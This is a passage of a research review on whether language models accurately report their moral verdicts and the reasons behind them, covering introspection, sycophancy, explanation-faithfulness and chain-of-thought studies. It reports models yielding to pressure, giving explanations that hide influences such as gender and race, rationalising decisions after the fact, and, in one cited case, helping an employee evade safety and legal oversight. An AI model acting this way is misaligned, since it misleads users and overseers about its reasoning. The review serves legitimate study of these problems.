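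Lindsey repeated this with 50 combinations of sentence and word. Planting a pattern for an unrelated word had less effect than planting the matching one. Planting the matching pattern later, while the model read the question about its answer, did not produce a similar effect. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten what it read. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many of the other models showed a weaker one.

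Lindsey's experiment is the closest counterpart in models to choice blindness. People who miss a swap fail to compare the outcome in front of them with what they intended, and the experiment tests whether a model makes that comparison. The text of the conversation is the same with or without the planted pattern, so rereading it can't explain why the model's answer changes. The model's report must therefore depend on its earlier activations, while a correction in Wu's test need not.

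Still, the result does not show that Claude is better at this than people, because a random word after an unrelated sentence is far easier to notice than a rejected photograph of a face. A fair human equivalent would be to ask someone to choose between two faces and then hand them a picture of a bicycle. The pattern may also have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. In that case the model would be working out anew what it would have said, not consulting a stored intention. Lindsey accepts that models could do either, or something in between.

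A follow-up with an open model is similarly ambiguous. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they started the answer with "Haggis is", the model tended to report the insertion. They then replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it would have stored for a request to describe haggis. In four of the five topics they tested this way, the probability that the model reported an insertion fell below 1%. The reverse replacement made it report insertions in answers it had written itself. Both kinds of replacement could work even after the answer was complete.

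The researchers interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. But the replacement also makes the request look different to the model. If the model sees a request for haggis, an answer about haggis will seem appropriate whatever it had intended. Both experiments also concern topics and single words rather than moral judgments. A model that can tell whether it meant to say "bread" might still be unable to tell whether it meant to condemn someone, let alone why.

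### How earlier answers mislead a model about itself

A false attribution may also change the model's later answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer, in most conditions after giving it advice supposedly from another model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible, but in 32.5% when that answer was replaced with "xx". When its first answer was visible and no advice opposed it, Gemma never changed its answer. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. If the bias extends to moral questions, telling a model that it condemned an act could make it more likely to condemn the act next time,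 much as false feedback shifted the political attitudes of Strandberg's participants.

Earlier answers can also lead a model to misdescribe its own tendencies. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each in new conversations. They named the octopus 37 times out of 40. In twelve other conversations, he asked for their second-favourite animal first, and they named the octopus in eleven. When he then asked for their favourite, they usually named a crow or one of its relatives.

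In ten of these conversations, the octopus came second and another animal first. Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have picked the octopus if he had started by asking about its favourite, and every answer was no or probably not. When asked how often they would name the octopus as their favourite, Grok and ChatGPT answered about 0% of the time and Claude gave estimates from 2% to 25%, although all three had named it ten times out of ten.

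Rereading gives the right answer in Wu's test but the wrong one here. A conversation that ranks the crow first and the octopus second suggests that the crow would win in any order, and an outsider who saw only that conversation would probably agree. The models missed the effect of order, just as the shoppers overlooked the effect of the stockings' position. We would expect this if the models were inferring their preferences from the text.

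One objection is that "you" has no fixed reference here. David Chalmers has suggested that a user's interlocutor may be the individual conversation, in which case asking about second favourites could create one who really does prefer crows. Schwitzgebel replies that an accurate model would then have said that a different interlocutor would have existed and chosen the octopus. That seems right, and anyone relying on the model would want to know this too. The test is small, though, and the choice of an animal matters much less than a moral verdict. Schwitzgebel also mentions a larger test of 22 models in which the octopus accounted for only 37% of the answers, so its popularity depends on the models and the prompt.

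### Giving way on moral verdicts

Studies of pressure do include moral verdicts. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o, two-option questions from a dataset of moral judgments. They asked each question with and without a remark that experts or most people favoured one option. The remarks contained no argument. When a strongly worded remark opposed a model's original answer, the models abandoned that answer 37.1% of the time on average if it matched the dataset's label and 36.8% of the time if it did not. On factual questions, they abandoned correct answers 31.8% of the time and incorrect ones 40.2%.

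Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure whether or not it improves their answers. However, the models' original moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, about what chance would produce. If the labels are unrelated to the models' answers, sorting those answers into right and wrong is almost the same as sorting them at random, so models should follow pressure at nearly the same rate in both groups anyway. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this problem by using dilemmas with no agreed answer and comparing each model with its own initial judgment.

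How often a model yields is informative even without reliable labels. Under strong pressure, Llama-3.1-70B changed between 10% and 13% of its moral answers, while GPT-4o-mini changed more than 60%. Newer models also change their verdicts to suit the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Reddit posts asking whether the poster was in the wrong. Each model judged the posts independently and also replied to the posters. Claude softened its verdicts least often, but it still cleared the poster in 27.7% of the cases where its independent verdict had gone against them. These studies concern moral judgment directly, but they measure whether a model keeps its verdict, not whether it can identify its original verdict.

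### A swap test for moral verdicts

No published study seems to have credited a model with a moral verdict it did not give and checked whether it noticed, though one may exist. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) includes several parts of such a test. For each first-person account of an action, the researchers insert "wrong" as the model's verdict in one version and "acceptable" in another, and they separately record the verdict the model gives by itself. They do this to measure how far the model defers to a user's opinion. To test whether the model notices a verdict that isn't its own, they would also have to ask it whether it gave the inserted one.

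A full test could begin with dilemmas like that of the driverless car. Researchers would run each dilemma many times in separate conversations to see how often the model gives each verdict. These frequencies matter because a model usually picks its words by a weighted random draw. If it has a 95% chance of saying "swerve", an inserted "stay" conflicts with what it was about to say, which it could in principle notice. If the chances are 55% and 45%, its activations before the answer don't record which way the draw went, so the model can't know what it said once researchers have replaced the answer. The main test should therefore use dilemmas on which the model nearly always gives the same verdict, with some close calls for comparison.

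The researchers would then replace the model's verdict with the opposite one, using words the model itself had written when told to defend that side, so that the style would not give the swap away. They would ask why it gave this verdict, and only afterwards whether the verdict was really its own. This order lets the model object without a hint, as Hall's participants could. Several other conditions would help to interpret the results:

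| Condition | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The model's real verdict stays in place, and the researchers ask the same questions | How often the model disowns verdicts it did give |
| The researchers credit the opposite verdict to another model | Whether an objection is only disagreement with the verdict |
| The real verdict stays in place, but the user says the opposite one is better | How much of the acceptance could be compliance |
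| A second model reads the conversation and the first model's verdicts on other dilemmas | Whether noticing the swap takes any information an outsider lacks |
| The researchers plant a pattern for the opposite verdict in the model's earlier activations | Whether noticing depends on what the model was about to say |

The model's explanations would be worth studying even if it missed every swap. Suppose a model almost always chooses to swerve, and the researchers make it appear to have chosen the barrier. If it then cites a principle against steering into people, that principle can't be what produced its real verdict. Judges could compare such explanations with those the model gives for its real verdicts, without knowing which are which, as Johansson's raters did with people's explanations. Catching every swap would show that a model knows which verdict it gave, but the model could still be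 wrong about why it gave that verdict.

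## Do the reasons a model gives predict how it judges slightly different cases?

Suppose a model says it steered a driverless car towards one pedestrian because five others were straight ahead. Anyone who believes this should expect the model to keep the car on course if the five and the one change places. If the model swerves anyway, its explanation was misleading. An explanation has what researchers call counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the model will do when features of the case change. Testing for this suits moral judgments because researchers can do it without already knowing what caused the judgment.

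Mayne and colleagues put 18 models through it. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the question, the answer and a slightly altered question, and predicted how the first model would answer the altered one. It also made this prediction with the explanation in view. The researchers then put the altered question to the first model and checked both predictions. They score explanations by normalized simulatability gain:

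NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate. Dividing by the possible gain matters when prediction is already easy. A rise from 90% to 97% is smaller than a rise from 70% to 79%, but it removes 70% of the errors instead of 30%.

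The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the task is to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Each altered question in these six was another case from the same data that differed in at most two features, which kept the alterations realistic. The seventh contains dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's choices about whom a driverless car should spare.

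Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. Averaged over the five predictors, NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%.

Some explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these "highly misleading", and they made up between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations in the ten models for which the paper gives a figure. The label is a little harsh, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without any explanation. Even a perfect predictor will also get some answers wrong if the model answers inconsistently. To measure this effect, the researchers ran two models repeatedly. Always predicting the model's most common answer would have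 given an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the 35.6% and 34.9% achieved with their explanations. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's.

The models also stated how confident they were. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence, 8.9 points at medium and 2.9 at low. The other proprietary models' explanations also helped more at high confidence than at medium. In contrast, people's confidence did not indicate how reliable their explanations for swapped photographs were. The pattern in models may arise only because they are more confident on the datasets where explanations help most.

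### Explanations of moral verdicts

The range of 11% to 37% mostly reflects medical and commercial predictions. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, average NSG was 6.0%, the lowest of the seven datasets, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. For all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models, the explanations made predictions of moral verdicts significantly worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, equivalent to predictors' accuracy falling from 70% to about 61% after they read its reasons.

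It is unclear why moral explanations scored so low. Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in difficulty and in the variety of their features. They also had to build the moral pairs differently, keeping the same kinds of characters and changing how many of each stood to die. When they tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, the scores were similarly low, at 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. This suggests a problem with socially sensitive subjects in general, although two datasets are weak evidence.

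This part of the study includes the dilemma in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 spared the women both before and after the researchers swapped the sexes. Before the swap, GPT-5.2 let the four men in the car die. It argued that swerving would take an active manoeuvre and create a new hazard for people outside the car, that safety engineers generally prefer to hold a course, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally. Claude cited a principle of "not taking active measures to cause direct harm". (The paper's main text attributes this principle to GPT-5.2, but in the full transcripts the words are Claude's.) All of these reasons applied equally after the swap.

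Mayne and colleagues classify GPT-5.2's explanation as a spurious attribution, meaning that it cites a feature with no influence on the choice, but the two verdicts don't quite establish that. In the original dilemma, a preference for staying on course and a preference for sparing women both favour the barrier. After the swap, the two preferences conflict, and GPT-5.2 spares the women. It may therefore have given some weight to staying on course but more to sparing women. If so, its explanation named a real but lesser influence and left out the decisive one. Running the dilemma many times with people of the same sex in both places would show whether GPT-5.2 prefers to stay on course when nothing else separates the options.

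Other studies also find that gender affects models' moral responses. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) uses dilemmas about preventing a nuclear apocalypse by abusing or torturing a woman or a man. People associate abuse with violence against women much more than they do torture, so the comparison can separate a general tendency to protect women from a reaction to one kind of violence. A self-report would have to make the same distinction, because "I protect women" predicts an equal gap between female and male victims for both acts. In *Harsher on Male?* (2026), models given identical descriptions of misconduct explained the behaviour differently depending on the person's gender. Such an explanation could cite only legitimate facts about the case even if gender influenced which facts the model chose.

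Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models conceal such influences when predicting people's incomes. Changing a person's education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to put complicated considerations into words, and are not hiding social bias. But if race seldom affected the predictions, an explanation that left it out would seldom mislead anyone about what the model would predict for a person of another race. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000, and its explanation discussed her job, age, education and the gender pay gap. When the description was changed to make her Black and divorced, the model reversed its prediction, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

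GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a different kind of reason. In a dilemma with five deaths on each side, it said that it was choosing arbitrarily and that gender should be irrelevant. Collecting one answer to each version of the dilemma can't show whether the choice was arbitrary. If it was, repeated runs should split between the options, and swapping the sexes should not change how they split.

### When another model writes the explanation

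Explanations can improve predictions without revealing much about the model's reasons. When the model kept its original answer, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a new one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, the range fell to 12% to 20%. Explanations might have this effect just by making the model seem unlikely to change its answer.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In all five families, the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. On the moral dilemmas, the advantage was 0.9 points.

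One example shows how a model's own explanation can be a better guide to its answers than another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined, while Claude's emphasized her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. When the case was changed to give her a longer time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' new answers when they read the model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

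Still, the borrowed explanations gave nearly nine-tenths of the benefit for the GPT-5 family. When Claude explains its own choice, nothing that happened inside GPT-5.2 can have caused what it writes, so its explanation has no grounding as an account of GPT-5.2. Explanations can therefore produce a substantial NSG without being grounded in the model they are used to predict. Only the remaining few points could reflect a model's knowledge of itself, and whether they amount to privileged access is disputed.

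### Comparing the stated reason with the one that fits the choices

Instead of relying on a predictor, researchers can estimate what drives a model's choices and compare that with what the model says, much as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, did this for individual decisions. They gave models from four families pairs of drugs, public policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes (for drugs: efficacy, adherence, safety and durability), and neither option was better on everything. The model chose one and named the attribute that had mattered most. From its choices on 400 problems in each theme, Freedman and Toni fitted the equation

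log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where p is the probability of choosing the first option, each d is the difference between the options on one attribute, and each β is that attribute's weight. Multiplying β by d gives an attribute's contribution to a particular choice. The driver of the choice is the attribute that contributes most to the option the equation favours.

The attribute that drives a choice is not always the one with the greatest weight. Suppose a model gives safety a weight of 1.0 and efficacy a weight of 0.8, and chooses a drug that is one level safer than its rival and two levels more effective. Safety contributes 1.0 to the drug's advantage and efficacy contributes 1.6. The model would be wrong to say that safety decided this choice, even though it could correctly report that it cares most about safety in general.

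On 100 new problems in each theme, the equation predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named drove its choice only 61.0% of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random, since when Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label, the models named border thickness as the most important attribute in only 0.2% of cases.

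The 61.0% figure probably makes the models look less self-aware than they are. Freedman and Toni compared each model's stated reason with the driver of the choice the equation predicted, not the choice the model made. The equation predicted the wrong option in a fifth of cases. In those cases its driver favours the option the model rejected, so a model that gives a reason for its actual choice is counted as mistaken. If every match came from the correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those would be about 76%. A separate analysis used the driver of the actual choice. The models' stated reasons differed from that driver 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, but 11% in the quarter where one attribute stood out most clearly.

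The researchers also deleted attributes from the problem for 314 choices where the model and the equation disagreed about which attribute drove the choice. Deleting the attribute the equation had identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Some of these choices would have changed anyway, because two runs of the same problem, sometimes with the options or attributes reordered, produced the same choice only 73% of the time. Even so, the equation identified the more influential attribute more often than the model did.

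Freedman and Toni's problems were not moral dilemmas. Everything the researchers varied had a label, as with the homes in Morris's study, and the model had to pick a reason from a list of four, which made its reasons easier to report. The description of a moral dilemma contains influences that nobody has labelled.

### Influences that a moral explanation would have to mention

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured three such influences in 22 models. They began with dilemmas that set a moral rule against some benefit, such as whether to kill a gang leader when that is the only way to save hostages. They then wrote variations that spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into family, while keeping the available actions the same. They asked for each verdict 60 times,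 varying the wording of the question and the order of the options. The variations made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgments shifted most when the victims were family (12.2 points), followed by when suffering was described vividly (10.5) and when benefits were stated (8.3). Most models responded most strongly to stated benefits, and family ties had the smallest average effect of the three. A model that explained its judgments with a theory from human psychology would therefore probably rank its own influences wrongly. The theory might still fit exceptions such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded more to suffering and family ties.

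The study did not ask the models to explain their verdicts. It also had no comparison in which the added words were morally irrelevant, so part of the effect may come from adding text of any kind. Its results still suggest that a test with one answer per question will usually miss some influences on a model's verdicts. If a vivid description of suffering raises the chance of a rule-breaking verdict from 20% to 30%, most runs will give the same verdict with or without it. An explanation that states a flat rule ("I don't kill, even to save others") will then usually predict the verdict correctly, even though it omits an influence that raises the chance of rule-breaking by half.

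Some influences on a model's judgment could not serve as moral reasons for it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) edits personal dilemmas by adding a sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, or says that friends agree, without changing the events. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to look for surprising behaviour in models' ordinary responses and then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, a model had helped an employee covertly get round safety review and legal oversight. The agent traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A model asked to defend that decision would be unlikely to mention an instruction about tone.

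Models also differ from people in the moral grounds they give for verdicts they share. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge the same 500 short cases and, for most types of case, choose their grounds from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of the verdicts. In one case, someone who should pay at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three human annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

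Machidon and colleagues caution that the stated grounds are not evidence of what caused the verdicts. Altered cases could provide such evidence. If models reject the excuse because of the theft, they should be more likely to accept an innocent excuse that is equally irrelevant. Another case in the study comes close to this test: someone who is asked about walking the dog replies that they walked him yesterday. Several models rejected this harmless excuse too, and again called it morally wrong. Those models may simply attach "morally wrong" to excuses they reject, in which case the label would be almost no help in predicting which excuses they accept.

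### What the score depends on

The same explanation can score very well or very badly depending on which altered cases are used to test it. If every version of the driverless car dilemma had kept the men in the car and the women on the crossing, and varied only their occupations, GPT-5.2's preference for staying on course might have predicted its verdicts perfectly. Scores can also depend on how much the cases are altered. Qwen3-32B's score fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues let more features differ between the two questions. Very different cases raise considerations that the original explanation did not need to cover, so a low score on them may be weak evidence that the explanation was inaccurate.

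The score also depends on the predictor. With Qwen3-32B as predictor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 0.34. With Gemini 3 Flash, which was more accurate without explanations, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 0.23. Model predictors may also make little use of the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that model predictors often predicted a text classifier's output by solving the classification task themselves. In one set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an explanation that treated words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" as signs of a dentist led to predictions no more accurate than one that treated academic words such as "professor" as signs that the person was not a dentist. A predictor given a moral dilemma could likewise report its own verdict, which would work well whenever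 the two models tend to judge alike. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used human predictors as well as models, and also found that explanations help.

Poché and colleagues then hid the names of the categories, so predictors had to learn what "Class 0" meant. Explanations that only revealed the category's name helped predictors more than any genuine explanation method did, even though they contained no information about how the classifier reached its decisions.

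Most of the positive results come from questions with two possible answers, but people usually seek moral advice in open-ended conversation. Mayne and colleagues describe extending their score to free text as an open problem. Karvonen and colleagues studied ordinary, open-ended requests, but they gave predictors explanations from three tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the tools helped predictors foresee the effect of an edit to the prompt better than the conversation alone did. The experiment did not test whether the model's own reasons would have helped.

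Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can test. They exclude claims about the model's internal computation or the training data behind the behaviour, so an explanation can fit their definition without identifying where a moral judgment came from. For example, two models could learn to spare the greater number from different texts. "I spare the greater number" would predict both models' verdicts equally well, but would not help anyone find out where either model learned that rule.

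## Does written moral reasoning produce the verdict or follow it?

A reason that a model writes after its verdict can't have caused that verdict, though it may still describe the cause correctly. Reasoning that comes first, known as a chain of thought, can affect the verdict because each fragment a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

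But even reasoning that comes first can be a rationalisation. The activations may already favour one verdict when the model has only read the case, and the model may then write arguments for it. Such a model would fit Haidt's account of people, in which an intuition settles the judgment and reasoning supplies support. Or the reasoning may lead to the verdict but leave out what shaped the reasoning. Suppose the victims' gender makes a model write about the duty not to swerve, and that paragraph then leads it to choose the barrier. The paragraph helped cause the verdict, but it would still mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's verdict when the genders change.

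### How the reasons change when the verdict comes first

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes. The people the car could save varied in number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The models either reasoned before choosing or chose first and then gave their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, judging an act by its results, such as how many lives it saves. The other eight were deontological, appealing to duties, rights or fairness, such as treating everyone as equals.

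The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. Averaged over all models, the difference was 0.230 when the reasons followed the choice and 0.052 when they preceded it. If every reason belonged to one of the two theories, the consequentialist share would be 61.5% after the choice and 52.6% before it. Consequentialist reasons were still slightly more common on average before the choice, although the paper's abstract describes reasoning at that stage as favouring duties. Deontological reasons were more common in dilemmas about gender (−0.143) and social status (−0.042), while consequentialist reasons were clearly more common in those about age (0.364).

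The verdicts also changed, so this shift may not mean that models justify their choices on different grounds from those they use when deliberating. On a measure of how often models saved the larger group, they scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they chose first. Models that chose first were therefore sometimes explaining different choices. A model that has already picked one doctor over five criminals can't easily appeal to equality, but it can appeal to the doctor's future contribution to society, which counts as a consequentialist reason. Samway and colleagues similarly suggest that models forced to choose at once rely on associations between kinds of people and then construct a consequentialist case. A fairer test would compare reasons only in dilemmas where a model made the same choice both ways.

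The prompts also differed by one word, which may have encouraged a different kind of answer. When the researchers asked for a decision followed by a "Scratchpad", the models overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in that condition. The relative lean towards duties also doesn't clearly extend to reasoning models. In five of six pairs, the reasoning model used more consequentialist reasons than a similar standard model that had been told to reason first.

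In some of the published transcripts, the model reasons before choosing, but its reasoning doesn't account for the choice. In a dilemma between five men and five homeless people, a model wrote that it might be "marginally preferable" to pick the group with higher social standing, then saved the homeless people. In another transcript, the model saves two men over two boys, partly because the men supposedly have a longer life expectancy. In a third, the model considers future contributions and dependants, then saves an elderly woman because of a possible "societal inclination to prioritize women". Gemini recorded the contributions and dependants but not gender, which none of the 16 categories covers.

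Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before the choice were more closely related to how often a model saved the larger group than reasons given afterward. They take this as a sign that reasons given before the choice are more faithful. However, the correlation is across models, so it could arise because models that often mention the number of lives also tend to save more lives, whether or not mentioning it led to any particular verdict.

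### Do models just sound principled?

Models might appeal to principles regardless of what they decide, because training has taught them that good moral answers sound principled. Kasat, Singh and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026). They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. Other models classified the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at Stages 1 and 2 reason from punishment and self-interest, at Stages 3 and 4 from social expectations and rules, and at Stages 5 and 6 from abstract principles. The classifiers put 86% of the responses at Stages 5 and 6, compared with an estimated 20% for people.

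The hypothesis is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The three classifying models mostly agreed with one another, but they had similar training and could share a bias toward principled language. The human percentages are round estimates, and the paper cites the Moral Machine as a source for its human baseline, although that experiment recorded people's choices and not their reasons. The results also conflict. One caption gives divergences from the human baseline of about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60. The main table puts 14% of responses below Stage 5, but a chart shows such responses from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% overall.

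The stated reasons could be true even if the scores were perfect. A magistrate may write every ruling in the same legal language and still decide each case for the reasons given. The models' choices did vary with the dilemma. Nearly all responses favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, but nearly all favoured following it in the doctor's case.

It would be more telling if the models' choices contradicted their reasons. Kasat and colleagues report such "moral decoupling" in some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. These models argued from abstract principles but chose actions that the researchers consider more typical of Stages 3 and 4. However, an action probably doesn't have a stage. One of the paper's charts treats breaking the rule as the principled choice, but a doctor can follow the rule and tell the truth out of respect for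 the patient's autonomy. Across all models, reasons and actions were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that confirming the hypothesis would require evidence from inside the models.

### Does the reasoning change the verdict?

Turning off a model's written reasoning is a simple way to test whether its verdicts depend on that reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) ran five models on 100 moral cases, three times with reasoning mode on and three times with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. Each model also named the ethical theory it had applied. The last column gives the average length of the reasoning in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

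| Model | Verdicts that changed | Named theories that changed | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably random. When the setting stayed the same, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 cases, and the theories it named disagreed on 4 to 22. The low figures for Claude and Gemini are also hard to interpret, because Claude wrote only a sentence or two of reasoning and Gemini's reasoning could be reduced but not switched off. Many of the cases are famous, so the models may have learned the usual answers. Still, these models could reach most of their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. When they did write reasoning, it may still have contributed to the verdict, even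 if they would have reached the same one without it.

Verdicts on everyday conflicts are less stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* asked four models to judge Reddit posts whose writers wanted to know if they were in the wrong. When the models had to explain before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8% of verdicts changed. When the researchers repeated the question unchanged, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of posts. The posts were more ambiguous than usual because the researchers included equal numbers from each of four verdict categories.

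However, moving the instructions to the system prompt (where developers put standing instructions) changed 22.5% of verdicts, even though the models still gave the verdict first. Explaining first may therefore have no greater effect than any other change to the prompt. Reasoning models were not much steadier, changing 19.4% of their verdicts in similar tests. When they visibly rechecked their conclusions under all three versions of the prompt, they gave the same verdict each time in only 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck the same cases, so rechecking is probably a sign of a difficult case and not a cause of instability.

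Other experiments show more clearly that the content of moral reasoning can matter. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies models that violate a norm under pressure, against their own judgment. Before acting, the models either reasoned about what was at stake or did a non-moral task of the same length. Llama-3.1 violated the norm about 30% as often after the moral reasoning as after the other task, and OLMo-3 about 72% as often. Extra writing alone can't explain that difference. In OLMo-3, about a third of the effect came from naming the norm, so some of the benefit may come from a reminder rather than an argument. A length limit also cut off most of OLMo-3's reasoning, so the model had to choose before it had finished.

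Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found that the form of the reasoning can also affect the verdict. They gave six OpenAI models 100 moral cases. When the models reasoned in four set steps and could draw on any ethical theory, 60.8% of their answers matched the datasets' labels. When they followed the same steps but had to use a single theory, 53.4% matched. Without the set steps, about 54% matched whether or not the models were limited to one theory. The labels are a rough guide to moral truth, but the differences in match rate show that some verdicts changed.

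### When is the verdict settled?

Huang and colleagues also scored how much each reasoning step drew on five ethical theories. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of the chains kept the same one throughout. These changes could reflect the weighing of different considerations, but they have other possible explanations. The leading theory typically received only about 35 of 100 points, so a small change in emphasis could put another theory ahead. Huang and colleagues also instructed the models to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives. And a model that had already reached a verdict could move from duties to consequences while adding arguments for that verdict.

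To look for an early decision inside a model, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the eventual answer from the activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes-or-no questions. It uses the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The researchers average these activations separately for the questions that the model goes on to answer "yes" and those it goes on to answer "no", then subtract:

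w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". If its predictions are accurate, the activations contained information about the answer before the reasoning began.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool (an outside program). In some cases the probe was highly accurate before the model wrote any reasoning. The researchers then altered the activations along the direction associated with the decision, which reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the reasoning often rationalised the new choice. This resembles a person defending a choice that an experimenter has switched, except that the model actually made the new choice. The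 altered activations may also have changed the decision partly by changing the arguments that led to it.

Some decisions can be read only later in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) applied probes to a model that could act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, about as well as a classifier that used only the text. By the end, their score had risen to 0.976. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that how early a decision can be read depends on the model and the task, though neither experiment concerned moral verdicts.

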